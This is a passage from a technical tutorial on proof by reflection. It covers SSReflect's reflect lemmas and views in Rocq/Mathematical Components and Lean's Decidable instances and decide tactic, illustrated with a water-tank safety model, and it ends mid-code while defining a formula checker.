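A member of `reflect P b` contains either a proof of P, in which case `b` is true, or a proof of not-P, in which case `b` is false. (The Rocq manual calls the constructors `Reflect_true` and `Reflect_false`, but these names do not work in code.) A lemma of this type for every input therefore gives both soundness and completeness. For the evenness checker `evenb`, it looks like this:

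```
Lemma evenP n : reflect (even n) (evenb n).
Proof.
apply: (iffP idP).
- exact: evenb_sound.
- by elim.
Qed.
```

The first line of the proof splits the claim into two implications. The earlier theorem `evenb_sound` shows that `evenb n` implies `even n`, and induction proves the converse. Library lemmas such as `andPP` and `negPP` combine existing `reflect` lemmas, so a compound property rarely needs a proof from scratch.

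A checker that is sound but incomplete cannot have a `reflect` lemma for its property, because it returns false on some inputs that have the property. One can prove only soundness, which means that the property holds whenever the checker returns true.

An ordinary "if and only if" would express the same equivalence, but it is less convenient in proofs. The Rocq Prover manual compares the two on this goal, where `~~` is Boolean negation:

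```
if b1 && b2 then b1 else ~~ (b1 || b2)
```

Case analysis on an "if and only if" lemma about `b1 && b2` adds two implications to the goal and leaves the `if` as it was. Case analysis on the corresponding `reflect` lemma, `andP`, replaces `b1 && b2` with true in one goal and false in another, so each `if` reduces to one branch:

```
b1 /\ b2 -> b1
~ (b1 /\ b2) -> ~~ (b1 || b2)
```

The example only illustrates the tactic. The second goal has no proof, because it fails when `b1` is true and `b2` is false.

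### Moving between the forms with views

A lemma that translates a statement during a proof is called a *view*, and the user applies it by writing its name after a slash. By convention, the names of these lemmas end in P. The most common ones are:

| Boolean form | Proposition | View |
|---|---|---|
| `a && b` | `a /\ b` | `andP` |
| `~~ a` | `~ a` | `negP` |
| `x == y` | `x = y` | `eqP` |
| `[forall x, P x]` | `forall x, P x` | `forallP` |
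| `[exists x, P x]` | `exists x, P x` | `existsP` |
| `connect e x y` | some path leads from x to y | `connectP` |

As a short example, take the claim that the tank starts at a safe level. The hypothesis is that the level is 6 and the pump is off, and the conclusion is that the level lies strictly between 0 and 12. SSReflect reads `0 < l < 12` as the Boolean `(0 < l) && (l < 12)`. The comment after each step contains the resulting goal:

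```
Lemma start_ok (l : nat) (p : bool) :
  (l == 6) && ~~ p -> 0 < l < 12.
Proof.
              (* (l == 6) && ~~ p  -> 0 < l < 12 *)
move/andP.    (* l == 6 /\ ~~ p    -> 0 < l < 12 *)
case.         (* l == 6 -> ~~ p    -> 0 < l < 12 *)
move/eqP.     (* l = 6  -> ~~ p    -> 0 < l < 12 *)
move=> ->.    (*           ~~ p    -> 0 < 6 < 12 *)
by [].
Qed.
```

The view `andP` turns the Boolean conjunction into a logical one, which `case` can split. Then `eqP` turns the Boolean test `l == 6` into the equation `l = 6`, and the arrow uses it to replace `l` with 6. The remaining goal, `0 < 6 < 12`, no longer contains `l`, so Rocq can complete the proof by evaluating it to true. An experienced user would write the whole proof as `by case/andP=> /eqP ->`.

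The same views work in the other direction. `apply/andP` changes the goal `a /\ b` to `a && b`, and the goal `a && b` to `a /\ b`. Rocq chooses the direction from the form of the goal.

### Which form suits which job

Booleans are better than propositions for case analysis. Every Boolean is either true or false, so `b || ~~ b` has a one-line proof that checks both values. The corresponding statement for an arbitrary proposition, "P or not P", has no proof in Rocq without an extra axiom.

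Boolean predicates are also better for rewriting. Two equivalent Booleans are equal, so a user can replace one with the other inside any larger expression. Equivalent propositions are not provably equal in Rocq without an axiom. The tactic `apply/idP/idP` splits the goal of proving two Booleans equal into two implications.

Another advantage of Boolean predicates is that Rocq can often simplify them by computation, even when a proof fixes only part of the input. For example, `false && b` reduces to `false` for an unknown `b`.

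Propositions are better than booleans when a proof needs to use the parts of a statement. A proof of "for all states s, P(s)" is a function, so the user can apply it to a particular state. A proof of "there is a state t such that P(t)" gives the user such a t, whereas a proof that `[exists t, P t]` equals true must first be converted with `existsP`. Similarly, case analysis on a proof of "A or B" gives one goal that assumes A and another that assumes B.

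### Types with decidable equality and finite types

The test `x == y` is available only for types with decidable equality, which SSReflect calls `eqType`. Such a type comes with a Boolean equality test and a proof that the test agrees with the proposition `x = y`. Numbers and Booleans qualify, as do pairs and lists of them. Rocq selects the right test from the type. Functions from numbers to numbers do not qualify, because no program can compare two such functions at every number.

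A finite type, or `finType`, also comes with a list of its elements in which each one occurs exactly once. Mathematical Components' *Library mathcomp.boot.fintype* provides this structure for `bool`, and for `'I_n`, the type of natural numbers below n. A pair of finite types is again finite, so Rocq can work out by itself that the tank has finitely many states:

```
From mathcomp Require Import ssreflect ssrfun ssrbool.
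From mathcomp Require Import eqtype ssrnat seq choice.
From mathcomp Require Import path fintype fingraph.

Notation state := ('I_13 * bool)%type.

Definition level (l : nat) (p : bool) (d : nat) : nat :=
  minn 12 (l + 3 * p - d).

Definition step : rel state := fun s t =>
  (t.2 == (s.1 <= 5)) &&
  [exists d : 'I_3, level s.1 s.2 d == t.1].

Definition init (s : state) : bool :=
  (s.1 == 6 :> nat) && ~~ s.2.

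Definition bad (s : state) : bool :=
  (s.1 == 0 :> nat) || (s.1 == 12 :> nat).
```

Here `s.1` is the level and `s.2` is the pump setting. In `3 * p`, Rocq treats true as 1 and false as 0. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, and `minn 12` takes the smaller of 12 and the result, so the level stays in the range 0 to 12. The Boolean `step s t` is true when some demand d takes the tank from s to t.

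On a finite type, a universal statement amounts to a finite conjunction of tests, so it can be a Boolean. The library defines `[forall x, P x]` as the test that the number of counterexamples is zero. Its lemma `negb_forall` is the equation

```
~~ [forall x, P x] = [exists x, ~~ P x]
```

and it needs no axiom. If a property does not hold of every state, a user can therefore always obtain a state that violates it.

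### Reachability

The safety of the tank concerns whole runs, not single states. For this, Mathematical Components' *Library mathcomp.boot.fingraph* provides `connect e x y`, a Boolean that is true when zero or more steps of the relation `e` lead from x to y. Its link to the logical notion is the lemma `connectP`:

```
Lemma connectP x y :
  reflect (exists2 q, path e x q & y = last x q) (connect e x y).
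```

The proposition here is that there is a list of states q such that each state follows from the previous one by one step, starting from x, and the last state is y. This is the definition of reachability a reader would expect, and it involves no search algorithm.

The program behind `connect` is a depth-first search. Starting from x, it follows successors recursively and keeps a list of visited states so that it does not explore them again. Rocq accepts only recursive functions whose termination it can verify, so the search also takes a counter that starts at the number of states in the type and decreases with each level of recursion.

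Gonthier and Mahboubi prove that this is enough by using an invariant. Whenever the search calls itself, the counter plus the number of visited states is at least the total number of states. If the counter reaches 0, the search must have visited every state, so it cannot have stopped too early.

The safety of the tank is then a single Boolean, with a lemma that states its meaning:

```
Definition safe : bool :=
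  [forall s : state, forall t : state,
     init s && connect step s t ==> ~~ bad t].
```

Lemma safeP :
  reflect (forall s p, init s -> path step s p ->
             ~~ bad (last s p))
          safe.
```

The symbol `==>` is Boolean implication. To prove `safeP`, a user applies `forallP` to the quantifiers, `implyP` and `andP` to the connectives, and `connectP` to the reachability test. To understand what `safe` establishes, a reader needs only the proposition in `safeP` and the definitions of `init`, `step` and `bad`.

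The name `closed` in the same library could mislead someone looking for inductive invariants. A set is `closed` under a relation if no step enters or leaves it, whereas an inductive invariant only requires that no step leaves it. The tank's reachable states are an inductive invariant but are not `closed`. A full tank with the pump off is unreachable, but a demand of 1 takes it to level 11 with the pump off, which is reachable. A safety proof should therefore state directly that no step leaves the set.

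### The type of safe states

A user can also build a safety condition into a type. In Rocq, `{s : state | ~~ bad s}` is the type of pairs of a state and a proof that the state is not bad. A controller step of type `{s : state | ~~ bad s} -> {s : state | ~~ bad s}` therefore maps every safe state to a safe state.

Such a type is awkward if one state can be paired with different proofs. Gonthier and Mahboubi illustrate this with the type of numbers x for which there is a k with 2k = x. They construct the element 2 in two ways, and Rocq rejects a proof by reflexivity that the results are equal, because they contain different proofs. In general, two such pairs may not be provably equal at all.

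A Boolean condition avoids this problem. It stands for an equation between Booleans, such as `~~ bad s = true`, and any two proofs of such an equation are equal by the lemma `bool_irrelevance`. Two safe states are therefore equal whenever their underlying states are. This needs no axiom, but the user has to apply the lemma because the kernel does not identify the two proofs by reduction.

The type of safe states therefore inherits the equality test and finite enumeration of `state`, so Boolean quantifiers work on it too. Its size equals the number of states that satisfy the condition, by the library lemma `card_sig`. For the tank, this number is 22, because 4 of the 26 states are bad.

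### Locked definitions

The tank is safe, so `safe` equals `true`. The kernel accepts a proof by reflexivity for `evenb 2000`, but rejects one here because it cannot reduce `safe` to `true`.

Mathematical Components deliberately locks the function that counts the elements of a set, along with the subset test. According to a comment in the source, Rocq may unfold the definitions in two terms when it compares them, and with definitions this large the comparison can become intractable. Locking prevents this, but it also stops computation. The Boolean quantifiers count counterexamples, and `connect` uses the number of states as its counter, so the lock stops both from computing.

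The Rocq manual describes a simple lock made of a lemma, `master_key`, which supplies an element of the type `unit`, and a function, `locked`, which matches on that element before returning its argument unchanged. Since `unit` has only one element, `locked x` is provably equal to `x`. However, to reduce `locked x`, the kernel would have to unfold the proof of `master_key`, which is opaque because it ends in `Qed`. Rocq never unfolds opaque proofs, so reduction stops there, even with a faster evaluator such as `vm_compute`.

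A user can remove a lock inside a proof by rewriting with its unlocking equation, but reduction may still stop elsewhere. For example, the library builds the list of elements of `'I_13` with the function `insub`, which branches on the lemma `idP`. The proof of `idP` is opaque, so reduction stops there.

MathComp-Analysis, a companion library for real analysis, provides another kind of Boolean that does not compute. According to Mathematical Components, the library uses classical axioms to define a Boolean `[< P >]` for any proposition P, including undecidable ones. This is convenient for proofs but gives no algorithm, so in a development that uses the library, the type `bool` alone does not show that a property is decidable.

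### Proving a faster program equivalent

The remedy is to write a second program that does compute and prove that it gives the same answer. The slow version stays in the statement, where it is easy to read and reason about, and the kernel runs the fast one. A small example handles quantifiers over `'I_n`:

```
Lemma forall_iota n (P : pred nat) :
  [forall i : 'I_n, P i] = all P (iota 0 n).
```

The list `iota 0 n` contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and `all` tests P on each of them. Neither function is locked. For example, `[forall l : 'I_13, level l false 0 == l]` states that the tank keeps its level if the pump is off and demand is zero. It does not reduce to `true` as written, but after one rewrite with `forall_iota`, the kernel can run the test on the numbers 0 to 12.

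The library contains some lemmas of this kind, such as `subset_all`, which replaces the locked subset test with a run through a list when the smaller set is given as a list. For `safe` as a whole, the user needs an unlocked program that searches over pairs of a number and a Boolean, and a proof that it agrees with `safe`. If the aim is only to prove safety, it is enough to prove that `safe` holds whenever the program returns `true`.

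CoqEAL, a library by Cohen, Dénès, Mörtberg and others, makes this technique systematic under the name *refinement*. It separates the choice of algorithm from the choice of data representation. The user first proves that a faster algorithm agrees with the simple one on the library's own types, where proofs are easiest, then replaces those types with efficient ones, for example unary numbers with binary ones. The user proves once that each basic operation on the new type matches the old operation, and CoqEAL derives that whole programs built from these operations match too. Trocq, a more recent tool by Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi, automates the transfer of statements between related types more generally.

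A refinement theorem adds nothing to the trusted base, because the kernel checks it like any other theorem, but it requires writing and maintaining two versions of the program. For a checker meant to run on large models, it is often simpler to write the fast program first, on plain lists and binary numbers, and to use Mathematical Components only in its specification and correctness proof.

### Proofs without named views

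Naming a view at every change of form becomes tedious, particularly where only one view could apply. Grégoire and Tassi (2016), in *Boolean reflection via type classes*, proposed letting Rocq find the view. Type classes are a mechanism by which Rocq searches a set of declared instances for one that fits the types at hand. The user declares the standard view for each connective and predicate once, and afterwards writes a generic name. To take apart the hypothesis `(a && b) || a`, SSReflect normally needs both `orP` and `andP`:

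```
move=> /orP[ /andP[ Ha Hb ] | Ha ].
```

With Grégoire and Tassi's generic view `lxP`, which works its way through all the logical connectives, this becomes:

```
move=> /lxP[ [ Ha Hb ] | Ha ].
```

Another of their views, `rbxP`, also works under quantifiers. It turns the Boolean test that some element of a list lies between 1 and 7 into the statement that there is an x in the list with 0 < x and x ≤ 7. The generic names make scripts shorter, but a reader can't tell from the script alone which lemma Rocq used.

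LeanSSR, which Gladshtein and colleagues built for Lean 4, removes most of the explicit switching between propositions and Booleans. Their example also uses `even` and `evenb`. The user proves that the two agree and registers the pair with the command `#reflect even evenb`. Lean can then simplify statements about `even` using the computation rules of `evenb`, so the user never has to mention the Boolean version in the proof script.

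LeanSSR also displays the goal after each step within a line, whereas Rocq displays it only after a complete command. This helps with SSReflect's dense style, in which one line may contain half a dozen steps. Gladshtein and colleagues tested LeanSSR by porting lemmas about sequences from Mathematical Components and by rewriting proofs from the finite-set part of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They report significantly shorter proofs in both cases.

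LeanSSR reverses SSReflect's convention by treating the logical definition as primary and the Boolean function as auxiliary. Gladshtein and colleagues chose this because Lean already encourages users to write decidable properties as propositions, with the type class `Decidable` supplying the computation.

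## Decidable propositions and the decide tactic in Lean

In Lean, an instance of the type class `Decidable` contains the program that decides a proposition. Lean looks up this instance when needed, and the `decide` tactic runs the program to prove the proposition.

### The Decidable class

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Basic Classes*, the class has two constructors. In Lean code, the definition is:

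```
class inductive Decidable (p : Prop) where
  | isFalse (h : ¬p) : Decidable p
  | isTrue  (h : p)  : Decidable p
```

An instance of `Decidable p` is either `isTrue h`, where `h` is a proof of `p`, or `isFalse h`, where `h` is a proof of `¬p`. SSReflect's `reflect P b` holds the same information, but its type names the Boolean `b` as well as the proposition. The function `decide` converts the instance to a Boolean, so `decide p` is `true` if `p` holds and `false` otherwise. Compiled code drops the proofs and keeps only this Boolean.

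An instance of `DecidablePred P` supplies an instance of `Decidable (P x)` for every `x`. Similarly, an instance of `DecidableEq α` supplies an instance of `Decidable (a = b)` for every `a` and `b` of type `α`.

### How Lean assembles an instance

Nobody writes a separate instance for every proposition. Lean's library has one for each connective, and each builds its answer from the answers for the parts. For "and" it amounts to this:

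```
instance [dp : Decidable p] [dq : Decidable q] :
    Decidable (p ∧ q) :=
  match dp, dq with
  | isFalse hp, _ => isFalse fun h => hp h.1
  | _, isFalse hq => isFalse fun h => hq h.2
  | isTrue hp, isTrue hq => isTrue ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

A conjunction is false if either part is false, because a proof of the conjunction would contain a proof of that part. The instance for `¬p` swaps the two constructors. Whether equality is decidable depends on the type. Numbers and Booleans have a built-in test, and for a new data type the user can usually add `deriving DecidableEq` to the definition.

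A quantifier over a finite type becomes a run through its elements. LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean's libraries, lists the instance for Booleans, which works like this:

```
instance (P : Bool → Prop) [h : DecidablePred P] :
    Decidable (∀ b, P b) :=
  match h false, h true with
  | isFalse hf, _ => isFalse fun all => hf (all false)
  | _, isFalse ht => isFalse fun all => ht (all true)
  | isTrue hf, isTrue ht => isTrue fun
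      | false => hf
      | true  => ht
```

Other instances cover `Fin n` (the type of natural numbers below n) and bounded statements such as "for all k < n". Mathlib extends this to every type that has a list of its elements.

The Lean developer Kyle Miller describes the result as a patchwork of decision algorithms that anyone can extend. He was answering a question from rzeta0 (2025) in *where to read about `decide`*, a thread on Lean's Zulip chat forum.

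### A claim about the tank

The following claim concerns a single step of the tank. If the level is between 3 and 8, the next level is not bad, whatever the pump setting and the demand:

```
import Mathlib

def newLevel (l : Nat) (p : Bool) (d : Nat) : Nat :=
  min 12 (l + (if p then 3 else 0) - d)

def Bad (l : Nat) : Prop := l = 0 ∨ l = 12

instance (l : Nat) : Decidable (Bad l) :=
  inferInstanceAs (Decidable (l = 0 ∨ l = 12))

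theorem one_step_safe :
    ∀ (l : Fin 13) (p : Bool) (d : Fin 3),
      3 ≤ l.val ∧ l.val ≤ 8 → ¬ Bad (newLevel l p d) := by
  decide
```

`Bad` needs its own instance because instance search does not unfold ordinary definitions. Without it, Lean would report that it "failed to synthesize" an instance of `Decidable`. `inferInstanceAs` makes Lean use the instance for the unfolded proposition. Writing `abbrev Bad` instead of `def Bad` would also work, since instance search unfolds abbreviations.

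To prove `one_step_safe`, `decide` goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the goal contains no variables from outside the statement. Here the quantifiers introduce `l`, `p` and `d`, so there are none.
2. It searches for an instance. Lean combines the instances for the three quantifiers, the implication, the "and", the "not" and `Bad` into one program that tries all 13 × 2 × 3 = 78 cases.
3. It reduces that instance. If the result is `isTrue h`, the claim is true.
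4. It gives the kernel the proof `of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)`.

The theorem `of_decide_eq_true` states that if `decide p = true`, then `p` holds. It establishes soundness for every `Decidable` instance. Its proof, which Schneeberger (2023) quotes in *of_decide_eq_true implementation*, does case analysis on the instance. If the instance is `isTrue h`, then `h` is the required proof. If it is `isFalse h`, then `decide p` is `false`, which contradicts the hypothesis.

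As with `evenb`, the kernel accepts the reflexivity proof only after reducing `decide p` to `true`, so it checks the 78 cases itself. The online textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* prints the proof that `decide` builds for a small example. That proof has the same short form and doesn't list the individual cases.

Instance search replaces reification here. It builds a program to match the form of the proposition and, like reification, need not be trusted. Miller suggests that `reflect` might have been a better name for the tactic.

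### Why the default mode reduces twice

In the steps above, the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns source text and tactics into complete expressions, evaluates the instance before Lean builds the proof, and the kernel evaluates it again. The first evaluation is there to find out early whether the proof will work. This helps when other tactics try `decide` speculatively, because failing quickly then matters more than succeeding quickly.

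The elaborator also does not unfold definitions marked *irreducible*. The kernel can unfold them, so an evaluation can get stuck in the elaborator even though the kernel could have finished it.

`decide +kernel` leaves out the elaborator's evaluation. In a discussion that Cheung (2025) started in *Not sure why decide fails on IsSquare*, Miller puts the saving at almost half the evaluation time when the proof succeeds. The resulting theorem is no less trustworthy, because the kernel does the same check in both modes. (A further option, `+native`, uses compiled code and does enlarge the trusted base, as a later section explains.)

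### Goals with variables

A proof often reaches a goal that mentions a variable introduced earlier. By default `decide` refuses such a goal and reports that it must not contain free variables. The option `+revert` turns the variables, along with any hypotheses about them, back into part of the statement. Random Issue Bot (2024), in *issue !4#11043*, prompted this example from Miller:

```
example (x : Nat) (h : x < 5) : x + 1 ≤ 5 := by
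  decide +revert
```

The statement to decide becomes "for every x, if x < 5 then x + 1 ≤ 5", and the instance for the bounded quantifier checks five values. Without the hypothesis `h`, there would be infinitely many values to check and Lean would find no instance. The option can also bring in an unneeded hypothesis that has no usable instance, so it sometimes helps to clear such hypotheses first.

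Miller gives two reasons for `decide` to refuse variables by default. Lean would have to choose between quantifying over the variable and evaluating with its value unknown, and either can take an unexpected amount of computation. The second option is also fragile. In Random Issue Bot (2023), *issue !4#994*, Miller shows that a handwritten `of_decide_eq_true rfl` proves that k + 2 is not less than 2 but fails for 2 + k. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second argument, so k + 2 reduces to a successor, whereas 2 + k cannot reduce until k is known.

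The `omega` tactic, which handles linear arithmetic, proves both statements. If a hypothesis such as `x = 3` fixes the variable's value, `subst_vars` replaces the variable with that value. Miller recommended this to Daniel (2024) in *bind free variable for decide*, where the goal was `x + 1 = 4`.

### False claims

A level of 9 is too high for the tank claim. If the theorem says `l.val ≤ 9` instead of `l.val ≤ 8`, `decide` fails with a message of this form, whose exact wording varies between versions of Lean:

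```
tactic 'decide' proved that the proposition
  ∀ (l : Fin 13) (p : Bool) (d : Fin 3),
    3 ≤ ↑l ∧ ↑l ≤ 9 → ¬Bad (newLevel (↑l) p ↑d)
is false
```

When `decide` reports that a proposition is false, the evaluation has ended in `isFalse h`, where `h` is a proof of the negation. The proposition is therefore definitely false, whereas a checker that is only sound may also reject true propositions. Putting `¬` in front of the whole proposition gives a theorem that `decide` can prove.

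The message does not include a counterexample. In this case, the counterexample is a tank at level 9 with the pump on and no demand, which fills the tank to 12. In a run from the tank's initial state, the pump is on only at levels 2 to 8, so the run never reaches that combination. The tank is still safe, but the one-step claim was too broad because it covered this unreachable state. For larger statements, a user can look for a counterexample with Plausible, a Lean tool that tests statements on sample values.

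### Stuck evaluations

If evaluation ends in neither constructor, Lean reports that the instance "did not reduce to 'isTrue' or 'isFalse'". This failure is not evidence that the proposition is false. In Cheung's example, it occurred for the true proposition that 4 is a square. The useful part of the message was the end, which showed the expression where evaluation stopped. Lean was comparing the square of `Nat.sqrt 4` with 4, and it could not evaluate `Nat.sqrt 4`.

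`decide` can fail even when the `Decidable` instance is sound, because of the data the instance receives. Morrison (2024), in *bad Decidable instances*, suspected the instances when `decide` could not check a two-input logic gate on all its inputs. Eric Wieser cut the example down until the only instance left was the ordinary one for equality of natural numbers. The failure came from some array functions that did not reduce. In the same thread, `decide` also got stuck on a comparison involving the fractions 1/2 and 1/3, because division of rational numbers is marked irreducible to keep it from unfolding into something unwieldy. `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, is the better choice there.

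#### Instances written with rewriting tactics

A user often has to write an instance by hand because the definition contains an unbounded quantifier. Evenness is an example:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_iff (n : Nat) : n % 2 = 0 ↔ IsEven n :=
  ⟨fun h => ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩, fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => by omega⟩
```

The theorem reduces the question to a remainder, which Lean can compute. It is tempting to build the instance by rewriting with it:

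```
instance (n : Nat) : Decidable (IsEven n) := by
  rw [← isEven_iff n]
  infer_instance
```

Lean accepts a `Decidable` instance written with `rw`, but `decide` gets stuck on it. `rw` uses the axiom `propext`, which says that equivalent propositions are equal, to rewrite one proposition into an equivalent one. The resulting instance wraps the real answer in a conversion, `Eq.rec`. In the discussion under Meiburg (2024), *Understanding which Decidable instances are computable*, Mario Carneiro explains that this conversion cannot reduce, because the two propositions are not equal by reduction and `propext`, as an axiom, blocks the evaluation. Instances written with `simp` can fail in the same way.

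The repair is to use `decidable_of_iff`:

```
instance (n : Nat) : Decidable (IsEven n) :=
  decidable_of_iff (n % 2 = 0) (isEven_iff n)

example : IsEven 2000 := by decide
```

This function evaluates the instance for `n % 2 = 0` and uses the equivalence only to convert the proof inside it. The kernel can determine the constructor without evaluating that proof.

#### Recursion that does not unfold

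Lean accepts a recursive function if it can verify that the function terminates. The simplest case is structural recursion, in which each recursive call receives a piece of the original argument, such as the tail of a list. These functions compute by definition and, according to the Lean manual, usually run fairly efficiently in the kernel.

Other functions use well-founded recursion, where the user proves that some quantity decreases at every call. Lean marks these functions irreducible, which is why `decide` could not evaluate the square root in Cheung's example. Until early 2025, `decide +kernel` could often evaluate them anyway. Since Lean 4.19, that no longer works in general. Figueroa-Reid (2025) found in *opaque recursion definitions break mergeSort decidability* that the tactic could no longer sort a list with one element.

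The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explained the change there. A function defined by well-founded recursion is internally a recursion on the termination proof, so the kernel has to evaluate that proof to get beyond the first call or so. This can take exponential time, and the resulting timeouts are hard to trace. Lean's developers also want to leave proofs out of the files that other modules load. Carneiro agreed that evaluation shouldn't depend on proofs but was unhappy that the change discourages people from using well-founded recursion.

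The usual repair is to add a step limit, known as *fuel*, and recurse on that. For the greatest common divisor:

```
def gcdFuel : Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, a, _ => a
  | fuel + 1, a, b =>
      if b = 0 then a else gcdFuel fuel b (a % b)

def gcd' (a b : Nat) : Nat := gcdFuel (b + 1) a b
```

The remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so `b` falls at every call and reaches 0 within `b` steps, before the limit of `b + 1` runs out. The user still has to prove this to replace the old function with the new one in a `Decidable` instance, since the instance must be correct whether the answer is true or false. The method requires a known upper bound on the number of steps.

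A high fuel limit adds little computation because the kernel unfolds the recursion one call at a time and stops when the function returns, even if fuel remains.

Lean can now insert the fuel itself when the decreasing quantity is a natural number. The function remains irreducible by default, but in version 4.27 users can again mark it `@[semireducible]`, which lets `decide` unfold it. Velleman (2026), in *Well-founded recursion on Nat*, tried this on a function for the greatest common divisor. Robin Arnez then ran the function on the 5,000th and 5,001st Fibonacci numbers, which take about 5,000 steps, and reported that it took about a second. However, `rfl` no longer proves the function's defining equation for unknown arguments, so a general proof has to rewrite with that equation instead.

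The tactic `decide_cbv` (covered in a later section) avoids reduction altogether by rewriting with proved equations, and it can handle well-founded recursion.

#### Too many cases

A `Decidable` instance that computes may still be too slow. Lean then times out, reports "maximum recursion depth has been reached" or overflows the stack. A user can raise the recursion limit, but the stack may then overflow. In Figueroa-Reid's thread, this happened when Junyan Xu raised the limit to 15,842 to prove by `rfl` that the binary logarithm of 2²⁰²⁴⁰ is 20,240. Compiled code computed the same logarithm without trouble.

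`+kernel` at best halves the time, which is not enough for a statement with far too many cases, but the user can often restate it to have fewer. For example, a claim about the tank over 25 steps could quantify over functions from `Fin 25` to `Fin 3`, one for each sequence of demands, and the instance would then have about 850 billion functions to try. The user could instead state a claim about single steps from a set of states, which has at most 78 cases.

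If the statement has to stay as it is, the user can supply a faster algorithm by declaring a new instance with `decidable_of_iff`. The existing instance for "for all k < n" tries every k, but a theorem may show that the property holds exactly when some quick test succeeds. Lean tries the most recently declared instances first, so it will normally choose the new one.

Speeding up compiled code does not necessarily make `decide` faster. In 2026 Lean gained faster versions of the bounded-quantifier instances, so a compiled check of all numbers below two million no longer takes quadratic time. Lean uses these versions only in compiled code, and the kernel still evaluates the original definitions.

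### Classical instances and computing instances

With the axiom of choice, every proposition has a `Decidable` instance, named `propDecidable`. Its definition in the Lean textbook starts from the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition p is true or false. If p is true, `isTrue` gives an element of `Decidable p`, and if p is false, `isFalse` does, so an element exists either way. The axiom `choice` then produces an element from the fact that one exists, but provides no way to compute which one it is.

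The instance becomes available when a file contains `open Classical` or a proof uses the tactic `classical`. It lets a user apply any theorem that assumes decidability, or write `if p then a else b` for any p. A specification can then branch on a predicate that has no definition, such as `harmed`. However, `decide` fails when it uses this instance. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* shows the error message, in which the instance "reduced to Classical.choice ⋯ rather than to the 'isTrue' constructor".

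Having a `Decidable` instance does not make a property decidable in the sense of computability theory. "This program never halts" has a classical instance for every program, but this does not contradict Turing's theorem because the instance provides no algorithm. Proof by reflection needs an instance that computes.

The user can repair the failure by removing `open Classical` or supplying an instance that computes. Because `propDecidable` has low priority, Lean prefers any other instance it can find, so `decide` would still prove the tank claim with `Classical` open. Some types have no better instance. Mathlib compares real numbers classically, for example, because no algorithm decides in general whether two real numbers are equal. A model with real-valued quantities therefore needs rational numbers or another method.

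The proof inside an instance can safely use classical reasoning. In rzeta0's thread, Miller writes an instance for statements of the form "for every proposition p, Q(p)". It evaluates Q at `True` and at `False` and returns `isTrue` if both hold. The proof that these two cases are enough uses the excluded middle, but the answer depends only on the two evaluations. With this instance, `decide +revert` proves that "p implies q" and "q implies r" together give "p implies r" by checking all eight rows of the truth table.

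"Computes" also has two meanings, which people on the forum often confuse. An instance is *computable* if Lean can compile it, and *kernel-reducible* if it reduces to `isTrue` or `isFalse`. The faulty `IsEven` instance above is computable but not kernel-reducible, because compiled code erases proofs and the conversions between them. Morrison argued for removing library instances that do not reduce, but Wieser disagreed because they still work in compiled programs. Miller advised Meiburg to test a doubtful instance with `native_decide`, which runs compiled code. If that fails, `decide` almost certainly fails too.

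### Comparison with SSReflect

In SSReflect, the Boolean appears in the statement, and the user moves to the proposition by naming a view such as `andP`. Lean statements use `∧`, `∀` and `=` instead, and the Boolean appears only inside the proof that `decide` constructs. Safety theorems may therefore be easier to understand in Lean, because they need no second lemma to explain them.

In SSReflect, a predicate is a program, so its author chooses the algorithm that decides it. Lean finds the algorithm by instance search, and the result can depend on which modules the file imports and the order in which their instances were declared. This lets Lean users adopt a better algorithm without changing the statement or doing the rewriting and refinement that SSReflect needs. But a proof by `decide` can become slower or get stuck after a change to a library that the proof's author has never looked at.

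A proposition can also have two instances. Both give the right answer, so Lean can prove them equal, but they may not be equal by reduction. An expression such as `if p then a else b` contains the instance it uses, so a lemma stated with one instance may fail to apply to an expression that looks the same but contains another. *List/BEq diamond* (Macbeth, 2023) reports a case with lists, which Lean can compare with `List.beq` or through their `DecidableEq` instance. The two programs are not equal by definition. *BEq Subtype* (Rossel, 2022) prompted a similar warning about types restricted by a condition. To reduce the problem, the Lean Language Reference advises writing simplification lemmas so that they accept whatever instance the goal contains, instead of having Lean search for one.

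Lean's developers have considered redefining `Decidable p` as a Boolean with a proof that it matches p. Turning a Boolean test into an instance and back would then return the same test. The change was apparently still in progress when Robson (2025) asked about it in *Definition of Decidable*, and the tactic reference still describes `isTrue`. The standard library of Coq (now Rocq) already has such a class, also named `Decidable`. Its two fields are a Boolean and a proof that the Boolean is true exactly when the proposition holds.

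## Writing a decision procedure and proving it correct

Instance search sometimes finds no program for a statement that a short program could decide. For example, suppose a state is a pair of a natural number and a Boolean, and the statement is that every state the tank can reach within 8 steps is safe. Lean has no instance for this because "every state" covers infinitely many pairs, although the tank can reach at most 26 of them. Similarly, the equation x + y = y + x covers infinitely many integers, but a program can confirm it by comparing the two expressions. In other cases an instance exists but is far too slow.

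The user can then write the data type, denotation, checker and soundness theorem by hand, along with a tactic for reification if the goals do not already mention the data type.

### A language of safety formulas

The following Lean code defines a small language for statements about a transition system. The system is a function `next` that returns the list of states that can follow a given state.

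```
variable {σ : Type}

inductive Form (σ : Type) where
  | atom    (p : σ → Bool)
  | not     (f : Form σ)
  | and     (f g : Form σ)
  | allNext (f : Form σ)
  | always  (n : Nat) (f : Form σ)
```

An atom tests the current state with a Boolean function. `allNext f` means that f holds in every next state, and `always n f` means that f holds in every state reachable within n steps, including the current one. Other statements combine these. For example, `not (allNext (not f))` means that f holds in some next state.

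So far a formula is only a tree. The denotation gives it a meaning:

```
inductive Reach (next : σ → List σ) : Nat → σ → σ → Prop where
  | here {n s} : Reach next n s s
  | step {n s t u} : t ∈ next s → Reach next n t u →
      Reach next (n + 1) s u

def Holds (next : σ → List σ) : Form σ → σ → Prop
  | .atom p,     s => p s = true
  | .not f,      s => ¬ Holds next f s
  | .and f g,    s => Holds next f s ∧ Holds next g s
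  | .allNext f,  s => ∀ t, t ∈ next s → Holds next f t
  | .always n f, s => ∀ t, Reach next n s t → Holds next f t
```

`Reach next n s u` means that u is reachable from s in at most n steps. `Holds` replaces each constructor with the corresponding logical connective or quantifier and involves no search. A reader needs only these two definitions, and nothing from the checker, to understand a theorem about `Holds`.

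### The checker and its proof

The checker follows the same five cases but returns a Boolean:

```
def within (next : σ → List σ) (p : σ → Bool) : Nat → σ → Bool
  | 0,     s => p s
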